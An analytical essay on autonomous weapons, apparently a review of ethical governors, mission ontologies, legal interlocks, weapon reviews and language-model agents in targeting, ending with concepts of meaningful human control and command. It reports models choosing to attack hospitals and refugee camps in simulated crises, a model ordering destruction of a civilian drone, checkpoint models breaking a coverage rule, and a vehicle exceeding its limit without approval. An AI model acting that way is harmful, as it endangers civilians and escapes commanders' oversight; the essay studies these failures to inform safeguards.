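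Arkin and colleagues say their research makes a major assumption, that machines can accurately tell targets apart despite the fog of war. Critics rejected that assumption early on. In *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare*, Sharkey called for a ban on lethal targeting by free-ranging autonomous robots and said that misunderstandings about the limitations of robots and AI were a major obstacle to stopping these robots.

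The designers' main defence is the certainty threshold. If the perception software's certainty is too low, the governor does not permit the attack, and the robot can move to get a better view. This works against blurred images and half-hidden objects, to which a good classifier assigns low certainty. It works less well against things that merely look like targets, because a classifier can assign high certainty to a wrong answer.

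The threshold also doesn't reflect how many civilian objects the weapon will meet. In another example with invented numbers, a drone flies over farmland with 5 launchers and 1,000 tractors, trucks and sprayers. It recognises all 5 launchers and mistakes only 1 per cent of the civilian vehicles for launchers, yet 10 of the 15 targets it identifies are civilian. A stricter threshold would reduce these errors, but it would probably also make the drone miss some real launchers.

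As a further safeguard, the weapon holds fire by default, and the governor permits an attack only when it has both a confident identification and an active obligation. Holding fire is less risky for a robot than for a soldier. Arkin and colleagues argue that a robot can put civilian lives ahead of its own existence and never needs to plead self-defence. But when troops rely on the robot to protect them, a refusal may get somebody killed.

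But when a constraint forbids an attack, a lack of evidence lets the attack go ahead. The software treats "Target is near a medical facility" as true only if it has evidence of a medical facility. A new clinic missing from the map produces no such evidence, so the software treats the constraint as false and the attack proceeds. The same happens when the sensors miss a fighter's surrender. Programmers could reverse the default by requiring positive evidence that no protected building or person is nearby, but the weapon would then seldom fire near a village.

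The strongest reply is to keep missions narrow. Arkin's design requires people to confirm the kill zones and the types of target in advance. Although Sparrow still finds something ethically problematic about autonomous targeting, he agrees in *Robots and respect* that confining autonomous weapons to narrowly restricted domains may make it much easier to distinguish legitimate from illegitimate targets. For example, if the same drone searches a closed military road with 5 launchers and 20 civilian vehicles, it will mistake an average of 0.2 civilian vehicles for launchers, and about 4 per cent of its apparent launchers will be civilian.

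In that case, the people who chose the road provide most of the safety. The governor would add most in a crowded area full of protected buildings, where the facts it needs are hardest to obtain. A governor is still worth having because it can stop a strike on a correctly identified target from hitting a hospital that is on the map, but it cannot make up for poor identification.

### Mission ontologies

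A governor checks each attack as the weapon proposes it. Brutzman, Blais and colleagues (2022), in *Doctrine and Ethics Compliant Autonomy Using An Ontological Framework*, put the check earlier, in the mission plan. Brutzman and Blais work at the US Naval Postgraduate School, and their approach grew out of sea trials with robot submarines. In computing, an ontology is a formal vocabulary that defines kinds of things and how they relate, so that a program can draw conclusions. Their ontology defines missions, goals, constraints and vehicles.

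The planner writes the mission as a flow chart of goals, and each goal has three exits. "Succeed" usually leads to the next goal. "Fail" marks a final failure and often leads to recovery or the end of the mission. "Constraint" applies when the vehicle detects that its current goal conflicts with an ethical rule.

For instance, a robot boat might have orders to find an armed vessel, warn it off and return fire if attacked, under ROE that forbid shooting while a civilian boat is in the line of fire. If the robot loses the vessel for good, it goes home. If a fishing boat drifts between them, the robot takes the constraint exit, which could lead it to move to another position or consult a commander before using lethal force. The designers separated the two exits because an ethical problem often requires a different next step than a breakdown does.

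Software then translates the plan into the ontology and checks it. The check relies largely on two relations. "canExecute" means that a vehicle can complete a goal, and "canIdentify" means that it can recognise when it is about to violate a constraint. If no boat in the mission can identify civilian vessels, the check can reveal this before anything leaves port. According to Brutzman and colleagues, the software can prove that no way of carrying out the plan violates a constraint, and that at least one way might achieve the goals. Plans with loops need time limits to ensure that the mission ends.

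The proof depends on what people have entered. "canIdentify" is a statement somebody makes about a vehicle, which the software does not check. The ontology also leaves out what counts as an imminent violation, so developers and commanders have to describe this separately in text and diagrams. The team acknowledges that its work assumes a robot can interpret its surroundings well enough to recognise an imminent violation. The plan therefore fails if a fishing boat is misidentified, as the governor does if a crop sprayer is misidentified.

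The ontology treats missing information more cautiously than the governor. It uses a standard language called OWL, which treats unstated facts as unknown rather than false. In principle, the lack of a report of a clinic would not imply that there is no clinic. The designers mostly found this a nuisance, because it led the software to infer that there were things not included in the plan, and they were looking at another language to avoid the problem.

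The main advantage of this approach is that people can read the result. A commander or a military lawyer can follow the flow chart, see what the boat will do when a rule prevents an action, and change that behaviour. The layout also copies the division of work on a warship, where the captain decides, officers direct tasks such as a search, and junior crew carry out single commands. If something goes wrong, investigators are more likely to find out whose instruction caused it.

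### Autonomous readiness levels

Somebody still has to find out whether the boat can recognise a fishing vessel. In *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Arkin, Wagner and colleagues propose a score, the autonomous readiness level, to help answer such questions. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funded the work, and two of the four authors work for the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin.

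The score has a number for legal compliance and, optionally, letters for ethical abilities beyond what the law requires. Zero means the proposed use of the weapon is illegal. One means it meets the legal minimum, as a military lawyer defines it, and higher numbers represent percentage improvements over that minimum. The letter A stands for a deliberate effort to reduce civilian harm as far as possible, and D for an ability to reason about hard choices. One example is whether to shoot a child soldier when the law permits it. The 2009 governor had no way to treat the child differently from any other lawful target. A weapon receives a separate score for each of the Pentagon's five principles for responsible AI.

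The evaluators break down the claim that the weapon acts ethically into smaller claims until they reach ones they can test directly. They call this structure an ethics knowledge graph. They then combine an estimate of the mission's ethical difficulty, an estimate of the weapon's capability based on its design and test records, and the weapon's observed behaviour in many simulated variants of the mission. The sample mission is the convoy between the hospital, the apartment building and the taxi.

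Simulation has an advantage over the battlefield because the testers know what every object is. They can put a crop sprayer where a launcher was and count how often the weapon attacks it. This lets them measure "canIdentify" instead of just asserting it, at least for the conditions they thought to simulate. Dust, damaged sensors and an enemy who disguises his vehicles are harder to reproduce.

The legal number is less convincing, because a percentage improvement on the legal minimum requires something to measure. An error rate would work for mistaken identity, but there is no agreed measure of excessive harm. A single number could also hide that a weapon is very good at identifying vehicles but bad at weighing harm, and a commander in a hurry will look at the number. Arkin and colleagues were still developing the graph and reported no scores for any actual weapon.

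### Weapons that lose contact with their commanders

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, November 2026) sets out the Autonomy Under Law Architecture for AI agents in general, including those that make purchases or sign contracts. The part on defence deals with a weapon that has lost its radio link and can no longer receive new orders or a recall.

Under the proposal, each weapon first gets an entry in an official register that ties it to the armed forces responsible for it, and another record names the accountable officer. Lawyers and planners then write the ROE, the commander's intent and the mission plan as documents that pair ordinary paragraphs with rules a machine can check. A component called the legal interlock tests each proposed action against those rules before the weapon acts. It can allow the action, deny it, or refer it to a person or a central system.

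The last two are of little use without a link, so the planners load clauses onto dedicated hardware inside the weapon before launch. These clauses specify the area, the period and the classes of target. The weapon's authority lapses outside those limits, whether or not anyone can reach it. When the link returns, the weapon reports what it did, and any order revoking its authority triggers a hardware stop. For some classes of attack, the planners could also require separate approvals from a commander and a legal officer.

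Blycha and colleagues describe this as judgment written in advance, and compare it to setting the prices at which a broker may buy and sell shares. A time limit deals well with information that goes out of date. If a strike on a launcher may no longer be justified by evening, the planners can let the authority lapse at noon. But if a school bus arrives at 11:30, a recall cannot get through, and the attack continues unless the onboard clauses cover the situation and the sensors detect the bus. Blycha and colleagues accept that anything the clauses leave out remains unconstrained. The planners would also need to decide whether a weapon already in the air flies home, lands or destroys itself when its authority ends.

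The architecture is better at establishing who authorised what. After an attack, investigators could see which officer approved the plan, which version of the rules applied and what data the weapon relied on, though not whether that data was correct. Such records could have helped to settle whether AI played a part in the 2024 strikes in Iraq.

Nobody has yet shown that the architecture reduces harm. Simulations comparing AI agents with and without it were still running when the paper appeared. The paper's detailed military example is a hypothetical search-and-rescue drone in the mountains, which does not carry out attacks. A second paper is to cover lethal autonomous weapons. Most of the authors work for a company that has applied for patents on the system.

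### Article 36 and software that changes

All of these designs rely on lawyers examining the weapon before anyone uses it. Article 36 requires a state to review any new weapon, means or method of warfare that it studies, develops, acquires or adopts. Reviewers ask whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it causes unnecessary suffering and whether its users can direct it at a military objective. Each state reviews its own weapons and need not publish the results. The United States carries out reviews under its own policy.

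The reviewers can examine a sample rifle and assume that the others will behave the same way. A weapon with a governor changes from mission to mission, even if its software works perfectly, because planners load new ROE, kill zones, thresholds and necessity levels each time. The reviewers therefore have to approve a range of settings. A weapon with a 90 per cent threshold may be lawful over open sea but unlawful over a town.

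Machine learning makes this much harder. Arkin and colleagues tried to avoid this problem in the governor by excluding any learning whose results people cannot read and inspect. The governor's constraints are explicit, and a lawyer can read them one by one. One component can adjust them, but only between missions, and the operator must receive an explanation of each change.

The identifications, however, come from perception software, which today is usually a neural network whose knowledge is spread over millions of numbers. Suppose that after lawyers approve the system, engineers retrain the network on new footage so that it recognises camouflaged launchers better, but it now mistakes 3 per cent of civilian vehicles for launchers, up from 1 per cent. The governor will then permit three times as many attacks on civilian vehicles, even though its constraints haven't changed.

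Blycha and colleagues think the duty to review should apply again in such a case, because the weapon in use is no longer the one the lawyers examined. They would record the exact state of the model in the register, check it repeatedly and withdraw the weapon's authority after any unauthorised learning. These checks would show that the model had changed, but somebody would have to test the weapon again to find out whether the change mattered legally.

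A full legal review after every update would be slow, and units at war would be tempted to skip it or to keep flying outdated software. A more practical rule would have the legal reviewers approve a set of tests and maximum error rates along with the weapon. Engineers would rerun the tests after each update, and the reviewers would reassess the weapon only if a result fell outside the limits. The simulated missions behind the readiness levels could serve as the tests. The software's learning would have to be switched off during missions, since nobody could rerun the tests before the next shot.

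The legal review of a weapon can become outdated even if the software doesn't change. An enemy who learns how the classifier identifies launchers can cover them with farm netting or park them among tractors, and the error rates that the lawyers approved will no longer hold.

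## Language models that interpret orders and rules

The ethical governor and the mission ontology both depend on people to translate each rule into code before the mission. A large language model, the kind of software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can work from the rule as the commander wrote it. In a language-model agent, the model also plans steps, calls tools such as databases and sensors, and acts towards a goal stated in plain language. The words still need interpreting in each case, which programmers do in advance for a governor and an agent does itself during the mission.

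### Rules of engagement as sentences

Solanki, Praharaj and colleagues (2026), in *A Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration*, built a small system of this kind. In their simulation, drones and ground robots guard a checkpoint with four gates. The ROE are short sentences in a file, and one requires at least one device at each gate at all times. When an order arrives, a search program picks the three rules whose wording is most similar to the order's. The language model receives these rules, the order and the position of each device, and returns a list of commands. The same model, given different instructions, then checks the list against the rules before any device moves.

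One test order was to send everything to the east gate immediately, which conflicts with the rule about coverage. Some models sent several devices there and left other gates unguarded. A coded constraint would have blocked such a plan, but Solanki and colleagues note that the model acting as checker could still pass it if the plan met the general aim of watching the checkpoint.

A language model works from the original sentence of a rule, which avoids one problem with Arkin's governor, where a rule that protected cultural buildings became a formula against attacking anything near them. But the governor tests every proposed attack against all its active constraints, while the model at the checkpoint receives only three rules. If a rule protects medical facilities and the order mentions "the white building behind the school", a search based on shared words may not find the rule. The checker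 could also repeat the planner's misreading, since both are the same model.

Four small models each received ten orders. Gemma-2B, the smallest, handled all ten correctly, and Qwen-2.5-7B did worst. Ten orders are too few to rank the models, because a single mistake changes a score by ten percentage points.

### A hostage in one of several trucks

In *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, the philosopher Jovana Davidovic (2026) considers much more ambitious agents. She imagines a commander telling an agent that nobody has programmed to look for hostages, "we think there's a hostage on one of these trucks, figure out which one". Her example is brief, but with the design she describes for such agents, the search might go as follows.

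The model first breaks the order into smaller goals, such as finding every truck in the area, tracking each one and looking for signs of a captive. It writes a short description of the situation and passes it to components that each do one job. One component reconciles the sensor readings. If radar measures a truck at 45 miles per hour and a camera tracker measures 38, the component can use the description to infer that both are probably following the same truck, from different angles and with different delays. In an older system, engineers had to write a rule for each pair of sensors.

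The agent can also combine video with written reports and intercepted messages. Suppose a drone shows four vehicles, a patrol reports "a small convoy" and an intercepted fuel request implies a different number of trucks. An older system might average the figures or discard one, but the agent could treat the discrepancy as a clue that some trucks are out of sight.

When a truck disappears under trees, the agent sends another drone or switches sensors without asking anyone. If its records show that shade changed the apparent colour of a similar vehicle on an earlier mission, it may accept a lower level of confidence than usual. Eventually it finds that three cameras have picked up a small amount of blue, consistent with the hostage's clothing. It then names the most likely truck and gives a probability and its reasons.

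A commander who believes the hostage is in the third truck may feel free to attack the fifth. But the three blue patches could all be one tarpaulin, filmed from three sides. Matching reports also misled Ray Ramos's platoon in Afghanistan. A commander might recognise the tarpaulin in the footage, but would have little chance of doing so from the agent's summary alone.

### What is in use and what is planned

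It is hard to find out how widely militaries use language models to interpret orders and rules. ICRC's *Collaboration without over-reliance* (2026) mentions a growing number of reports of AI in targeting, including in Gaza, Venezuela, Iran and Lebanon. But "AI" in such a report might mean an image classifier or a language model, and the two fail in different ways. In *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026), Wood, Robbins and colleagues therefore want researchers and governments to name the particular system they mean.

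Much of the public evidence concerns language models that help staff to read and plan. The data company Palantir says users can question its MetaConstellation platform in plain English. The platform combines data from satellites, radar and other sources. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) lists US programmes in which Anthropic's Claude summarises intelligence on a classified network and a version of Meta's Llama proposes courses of action. Another programme, Thunderforge, is piloting agents for planning and wargaming at two US regional commands, with human oversight.

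Language models have also been used closer to the decision to fire. According to Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026), they identified and prioritised targets in Iran. This use still falls short of an agent that sets its own sub-goals and directs its own sensors. Anduril, an American arms company, sells a platform called Lattice that combines data from thousands of sensors and can task drones, but Davidovic knows of no public evidence that it has a language-model agent at its core.

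The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 calls for agents in everything from campaign planning to "kill chain execution" (the kill chain is the sequence from finding a target to striking it). Days later, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced a $100 million prize for software that would let people direct autonomous vehicles in plain language. Davidovic also points to the use of agents for similar work in civilian industry, and to what the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon revealed about military use. This evidence makes it likely that armed forces will use such agents, but it doesn't establish that any such agent has yet chosen a target.

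### Davidovic's argument

Davidovic's first premise is that four features make agents useful for combining intelligence and managing a battle, and her second is that each of them also transfers decisions from people to software. The table shows how both premises apply to the trucks.

| Feature | What the agent does | What the software now decides |
|---|---|---|
| Initiative | Sends another drone when a truck disappears | When the evidence is sufficient and when to consult a person |
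| Interpretation | Combines video, radar and written reports | What the evidence and the instructions mean |
| Goal-directedness | Divides the order into smaller goals and reorders them | What the commander's intention requires |
| Dynamic memory | Accepts lower confidence because of an earlier mission | Which past events matter to the present case |

Programmers could tell the agent to consult a person whenever its confidence is low. Davidovic thinks this would not keep the decision with people, because the language model would still interpret the instruction.

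Her third premise concerns what human judgment is for. Some people want it for safety, and others for the sake of responsibility, human dignity or stable institutions. She proposes a minimum that all of them should accept, that human judgment must be a key part of explaining and justifying what happened. If somebody asks why the army struck one truck and spared another, the answer should refer to a person's judgment.

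The fourth premise is that commanders usually strike a target largely because of the intelligence that identified and assessed it. If an agent selected and interpreted that intelligence, the commander who approves the strike is judging information that the agent has already interpreted. Davidovic concludes that using agents to select and interpret intelligence in lethal operations is incompatible with the human judgment that current policy proposals require. She does not extend this conclusion to every military use of agents.

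She considers three objections. The first is that developers and testers have already exercised human judgment, and that many policy proposals allow for judgment before deployment. She agrees that people need not make every decision. But the agent sets its own sub-goals and changes its plan based on what it has stored, so she doubts that the intentions of the developers or the commander could explain the outcome.

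A critic might also propose that people supervise the agent while it works. Davidovic takes this seriously, since true oversight would satisfy at least some of those who call for human judgment. However, no person could follow so many decisions in real time, so another agent or AI tool would have to monitor them, and it would have to interpret as well. The human supervisors would then be judging whether the software was working properly, not whether the truck is a lawful target.

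Finally, Davidovic argues that even if a person approves every strike, information withheld from that person may explain a mistake. In Davidovic's example, a police officer tells a prosecutor that somebody resembling the suspect was nearby and that the suspect owns the right type of gun, but leaves out a video that proves the suspect's alibi. The prosecutor charges an innocent man. She signed the papers, but the officer's choice to leave out the video explains the mistake.

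The case is convincing evidence that a signature is not enough, but less convincing evidence that the commander's judgment counts for nothing, because commanders have always relied on intelligence officers who decide what to pass on. A court can also question the police officer and hold them responsible, whereas there may be no such person when an agent leaves out a report. Davidovic's argument is therefore strongest where agents have replaced the analysts between the sensors and the commander. If an analyst opens the camera feeds, recognises the tarpaulin and warns the commander, her judgment helps explain what happens next, even though the agent found the footage.

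People can also keep some decisions for themselves by enforcing limits outside the model. *An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness* (2026) describes language models that fly drones inside a geofence, a boundary enforced by separate code. The server refuses any command to cross the boundary, however the model interpreted its instructions. This works well for limits on place and would work for limits on time. It is much harder to do for terms like "combatant" or "enough evidence", because applying them requires interpreting the scene first.

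### A ban, or less reliance on human judgment

Davidovic sees two options for governments. One is to ban language-model agents from combining intelligence and managing battles. She considers this unrealistic because such agents are already used for similar purposes, but she leaves open whether a ban would be right in an ideal world.

She would prefer governments to stop treating human judgment as the central safeguard where it has no real effect. They would put more work into testing, including testing people and machines together, and require safeguards that no language model interprets. They would also limit how far human judgment may be from the outcome, depending on why they wanted that judgment. She would keep people involved where they can reduce a risk, such as faulty object recognition in one-way attack drones.

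This is reasonable if human judgment is meant to ensure safety, since a well-tested agent might make fewer mistakes than a tired staff. Testing is much less useful to people who want somebody to answer for each death, and it would not satisfy those who read IHL as requiring a human to evaluate each attack.

### Tests on the law of war

Her second course depends on good tests, and few exist so far. Opinio Juris reports that the tests AI companies use to decide whether a model is safe enough to sell do not cover international law or military decision support.

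Mavi, Găitan and Coronado (2025), in *From Rogue to Safe AI*, gave eight models prompts that openly asked for violations of IHL. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) reports that most of the models refused more than 90 per cent of the 322 prompts, and that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o3-mini and GPT-4o refused more than 98 per cent. It calls the models' ability to refuse fragile, because the violations were easy to recognise. A model that refuses to help bomb a hospital might still propose a strike on a convoy beside one if the officer's question does not mention the hospital.

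*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used harder cases. It asked nine models what to do in 136 scenarios based on conflicts since 1945, with the names removed. The compliance score is the percentage of times a model's recommendation respected a legal constraint when one applied.

| Model | Compliance score | Refused to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.0% | 8.1% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 88.5% | 18.4% |
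| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.0% | 10.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 82.2% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 79.0% | 2.9% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 75.6% | 5.1% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 38.5% | 0.7% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 35.0% | 1.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 31.0% | 1.5% |

Even if 92 per cent of a model's recommendations were lawful, a staff that accepted all of them would break the law about 80 times in 1,000 decisions of similar difficulty. Li and colleagues ran the models in January and February 2026, and newer models may do better.

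The models that mentioned the relevant legal constraints most often also complied most often. Li and colleagues infer that most violations occurred because the model failed to notice that a rule applied. Explicit reasoning before the answer reduced violations, so it may help models notice more of the rules that apply. Refusals did not reliably indicate legal understanding. The three commercial models refused scenarios linked to the Arab-Israeli conflict, but no model refused any scenario set in the former Soviet Union, although the violence was similar.

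The last three models in the table are small enough to run on a laptop, and a weapon that must work without a radio link might have to carry one like them. Engineers often compress such models by storing their numbers less precisely. At the strongest compression, Llama-3.2-3B's compliance fell from 31.0 to 7.5 per cent, and the model still took an average of 17 seconds per decision. Solanki and colleagues used the same degree of compression for the model that handled all ten checkpoint orders correctly. The tasks probably explain much of the difference, since keeping a robot at every gate is far simpler than recognising a protected site in an account of a battle.

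There are two reasons for caution about the scores in *WARBENCH*. First, the three language models that graded the answers (GPT-5.4 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2) were also among those tested. A majority vote limits the effect of a model favouring its own answers, but graders from outside the test would have been better. Second, three experts in military law wrote the graders' checklists, including one for proportionality, and experts disagree about how much civilian harm is excessive. Other experts might have accepted some of the recommendations counted as disproportionate force, which made up 38 per cent of the violations. Attacks on protected sites, at 27 per cent, are less open to dispute.

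Drinkall tested what models choose when nobody asks them about the law. GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1 each played all the countries in 30 simulated crises, picking actions from a menu. LLaMA-3.1 attacked a purely civilian target, such as a hospital or a refugee camp, in about two thirds of its simulations, GPT-4o in about a third and Gemini-2.5 in about a sixth. Half of the 30 actions on the menu were strikes, which Drinkall admits may have encouraged aggression. He had no human players for comparison, and the models are now old. The results are weak evidence about any system in service, but they show that a model can choose an unlawful target without being asked to.

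Agents also have trouble identifying targets. In *Engagement-Aware Agentic Pursuit-Evasion* (2026), three models directed drones against intruders, some of which were harmless civilian drones. Claude Haiku 4.5 recognised one of these as civilian and sent two drones to capture it. Gemini 2.5 Flash classified the same drone as hostile but also chose to capture it. GPT-5 Nano ordered its destruction, and the only reason it gave was that the drone was close. All three models misjudged at least one civilian drone.

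### What a sound test would measure

A better test would use pairs of scenarios that differ in one legally relevant fact, such as whether a fighter drops his rifle or keeps it. The right answer should change with that fact and stay the same when the testers reword the order. The testers would count attacks that the model wrongly permits separately from those it wrongly forbids, because a model that forbids every attack would otherwise appear to comply fully with the law.

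How a test scores refusals can change its result considerably. *An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness* reports 123 failures in 1,037 trials over all its missions if a model's verbal refusal to fly counts as a success. In 49 trials of one mission, the model refused in words, so the geofence was never tested. A stricter rule that counts those trials as failures raises the total to 172. The experimenters judged every trial from the drone's flight data instead of the model's own account, and tests of targeting agents should likewise use the simulator's records.

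For proportionality, testers could give the same cases to the model and to a large group of officers and lawyers, then check whether the model's answers fall within the range of theirs. A model whose answers fall outside that range would be hard to defend. If they fall within it, the model's judgments are at least no more extreme than those of the people it advises.

None of these measures would test Davidovic's main concern, which is what the agent leaves out before a person sees the result. Experimenters could test that by planting contrary evidence. In the hostage example, they could have one camera out of dozens show clearly that the blue patch is a tarpaulin, then count how often that footage, or a plain warning about it, reaches the commander. Human intelligence staff should do the same exercise, since they leave things out too.

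## What human judgment and human control require

Proposals on military AI call for human judgment, control, command or responsibility, sometimes all in the same paragraph. These are four different things, and a person can have one without the others.

### Judgment, control, command and responsibility

Judgment means weighing facts and reasons to reach a conclusion, for instance that a shape under some trees is a rocket launcher, or that attacking it would cause excessive harm. Control is the power to make a weapon do something or stop doing it. Command is the authority to set a mission and give orders for it. Responsibility means that others can fairly ask a person to answer for what happened.

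An analyst who sees a family walk into the yard just before the missile hits may judge the situation correctly but have no control over it. If a technician has an abort switch but a blank screen, he or she has control but no information on which to base a judgment. A general can command the whole operation without knowing about this strike, and may still be held responsible for it. The 2021 opinion of the French Ministry of Defence's ethics committee reproduces the rule on commanders' liability from the Rome Statute, the treaty that founded the International Criminal Court. The rule covers crimes by forces under a commander's effective control, and assumes that the commander had enough control to act, but does not require him or her to have judged each attack.

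Whether a government promises human judgment or human control affects what it has committed to. American policy requires appropriate levels of human judgment, which people could in principle exercise at a desk weeks before an attack. Human control, by contrast, suggests that somebody can still intervene.

### Tracking and tracing

Article 36, a British campaign group named after the treaty article on weapon reviews, has promoted the phrase "meaningful human control" since 2013. Amoroso and Tamburrini write in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?* that the phrase caught on with governments partly because it is ambiguous. It also let diplomats put off the argument over where automation ends and autonomy begins, but it left open what makes control meaningful.

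Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven published the best-known philosophical answer in 2018. They started from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, which holds that people control their actions when those actions come from a mechanism that is their own and responds to reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extended this theory to systems of people and machines, and arrived at two conditions for human control, which they call tracking and tracing.

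Tracking requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts those reasons depend on. Suppose a launcher is being attacked because it is firing rockets, and the presence of a family nearby would be a reason to hold back. If a family arrives, the attack should stop. Either an operator or the software could stop it, since tracking concerns how the whole system behaves. A soldier who presses "fire" whenever a computer prompts him does not contribute to tracking, because he would press it whether or not the family was there.

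Tracing requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system underst
its capabilities and possible effects, and that others may rightly hold that person responsible for those effects. An untrained operator who signs a form does not meet this condition, nor does an engineer who understands the classifier perfectly but does not know that the army plans to use it over a town.

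A weapon can meet either condition without the other. An officer who lays an anti-personnel mine may understand exactly what it will do, so the mine easily meets the tracing condition, but it completely fails the tracking condition. A learned classifier might respond correctly to almost every relevant fact even though nobody understands it well enough to answer for its mistakes.

The tracking condition does not settle whose view the weapon should follow when a commander, a lawyer and a designer disagree about how much civilian harm is excessive, as the experts in the proportionality experiment did. Tracking is also hard to verify, because testers need to know how the weapon would behave in situations that have not yet arisen. The account allows a weapon to be under meaningful control while nobody is watching it, which will not satisfy anyone who wants a person to decide on each death.

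### Five levels of control

Amoroso and Tamburrini wrote their 2019 report for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics critical of autonomous weapons. They want the human to act as a fail-safe against unlawful attacks, make it possible to hold somebody accountable, and ensure that a moral agent takes the decisions that affect people's lives. They doubt that any single formula can secure all this for every weapon. They think the Dutch government's "wider loop" approach, which places human control at the planning stage, is too permissive for a weapon that searches for targets among civilians. They also think a rule that a person must approve every attack would be too strict, because it would ban defensive guns that hardly anyone has called unlawful.

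They therefore adapt a scale by the roboticist Noel Sharkey and say when each level would be acceptable.

| Level | Software | Person | Acceptable when |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Does not select targets | Selects the target and starts the attack | By default |
| L2 | Suggests alternative targets | Chooses which to attack | By default |
| L3 | Selects a target | Must approve the attack | People chose the target during planning, or a person confirms that no civilians are present |
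| L4 | Selects and attacks | Supervises and can override or abort | The weapon defends an occupied site or vehicle |
| L5 | Selects and attacks | Sets the mission goals beforehand | Never |

States would agree on the exceptions to L1 and L2 and write them as if-then rules. The "if" part describes the mission, its location and how the weapon works, and the "then" part gives the lowest permissible level of human control. For example, a planned attack on a known bunker could go ahead at L3, with a person confirming that nothing at the site has changed. Loitering, learned decision-making and swarming all make a weapon less predictable, so they count in favour of L1 or L2.

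The scale lets the level of control vary with the circumstances, which a single formula cannot do. But a level only describes how tasks are divided between person and weapon, so an officer at L2 may know a great deal about the targets offered or almost nothing. Amoroso and Tamburrini therefore added that the weapon must present its data in terms people can understand and explain its proposals. They admitted that most deep neural networks could not do this, and concluded that weapons without these abilities were incompatible with meaningful control. Research on explaining such networks has continued since, but most perception software still relies on them, so a strict reading of the requirement would exclude much of what armed forces now use.

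### Command instead of control

In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) think control is the wrong thing to ask for. Supervising a weapon closely requires a radio link, which an enemy can jam, and slows the weapon to human speed. They see little point in buying an autonomous system and then preventing it from acting autonomously.

Hepworth and colleagues instead propose mission command, a practice that goes back to the Prussian army. A commander states the mission's purpose, the intended result and the limits, and lets subordinates decide how to get there. Under their proposal, the machine would be a subordinate that acts within the commander's intent. The philosopher Kate Devitt had already used the phrase "meaningful human command" in 2023 for a plan in which commanders write directives in advance, much as patients do for their medical care.

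A fictional evacuation illustrates this. A robot vehicle has to carry an unconscious soldier to hospital. The commander picks one of three routes and tells the vehicle to put concealment before speed. The vehicle must notify him, with a recommendation, if a change of route would add more than 5 per cent to the journey time. It slows down because it is raising too much dust, but this adds only 2 to 3 per cent, so it needs no permission. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the detour would add 7 per cent. The vehicle's message does not get through, so it takes the detour without approval. The commander approves it when contact returns.

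Few people would object, since the soldier might have died while the vehicle waited. But the vehicle exceeded its limit because it could not contact anyone. If the mission had been an attack and the limit had concerned the search area or the expected civilian deaths, the same reasoning would let a weapon strike first and obtain approval later. *Meaningful Human Command* has no example of an attack, so it is unclear which limits it would treat as absolute.

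Hepworth and colleagues concede that mutual trust, one of the principles of mission command, does not carry over to machines. A vehicle does not trust its commander, even if the commander has confidence in it. The difference also matters for discipline. A lieutenant who exceeds orders knows he may have to justify himself to a court martial, which is partly why his superiors can give him latitude.

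### The French committee's two duties

The French Ministry of Defence's committee proposed keeping people in command and setting firmer limits on machines. Its eighteen members included retired generals, lawyers, engineers and a neurologist. The committee's 2021 opinion divides advanced weapons into two classes.

The committee defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as one that can change its own rules of operation, particularly those on engaging targets, and go beyond the framework that people set for it. Such a system can compute decisions and act on them without the military command assessing the situation. The committee wants France to refuse to use, make or export these weapons because they would break the chain of command and undermine the constitutional principle that France's political leaders can freely decide how to use its armed forces.

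Like a fully autonomous system, a partially autonomous lethal weapon system identifies, classifies, intercepts and engages targets, but the command assigns it these tasks after assessing the situation. The command takes responsibility for that decision and sets conditions and limits of time and space. The weapon must also have safeguards against failure, misuse, and the command giving up its duties of situation assessment and reporting.

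In situation assessment, a commander considers everything that bears on the military situation and decides what to do. This covers more than compliance with the law and the ROE. A commander might call off a lawful strike because the noise would reveal his own troops, or because a ceasefire is close. Reporting keeps the rest of the chain of command informed, so that a superior who knows about the ceasefire can step in. If a commander delegates to a weapon without assessing the situation, the weapon in effect operates independently of his judgment, and if nobody reports, the commander in effect fights independently of his superiors.

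The prohibited class is narrow. French joint doctrine describes a "fully autonomous" system as one that nobody can control or deactivate, and hardly any army would want to buy one. Many weapons in the permitted class would count as autonomous weapons under the definition the ICRC and the Pentagon use, so limits on autonomous weapons depend mostly on the conditions set for the permitted class.

The main condition is the framework that the command sets for each mission. If an urgent situation requires a new framework, the weapon may not adopt it by itself. Somebody must alert the chain of command, which must explicitly approve the change. One weapon also may not give another a mission outside the original framework without approval. A weapon under these guidelines could not do what the evacuation vehicle did unless its framework already allowed a detour after a loss of contact.

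Only the chain of command may change targets or cancel a mission. The sensible reading of this rule is that the framework should contain constraints under which a weapon holds fire, such as when civilians appear during an attack, and that obeying them does not count as cancelling the mission, even if a literal reading might suggest it does. The command must also systematically evaluate the consequences of lethal actions. This matters most when a weapon is due to make several attacks, because the result of one may show that it is misidentifying its targets.

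Supervisors must have enough information to follow the mission, predict what the system will do next and take over if necessary. The committee lists several means of control, including constant communication, tracking of the weapon's position, a way to abort, self-destruction if the link fails, and orders confirmed by two separate routes. It also warns against using people as a last resort for situations that the automation cannot handle. Someone who has been idle for hours is poorly placed to take over suddenly in an emergency.

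### The right to disagree with the machine

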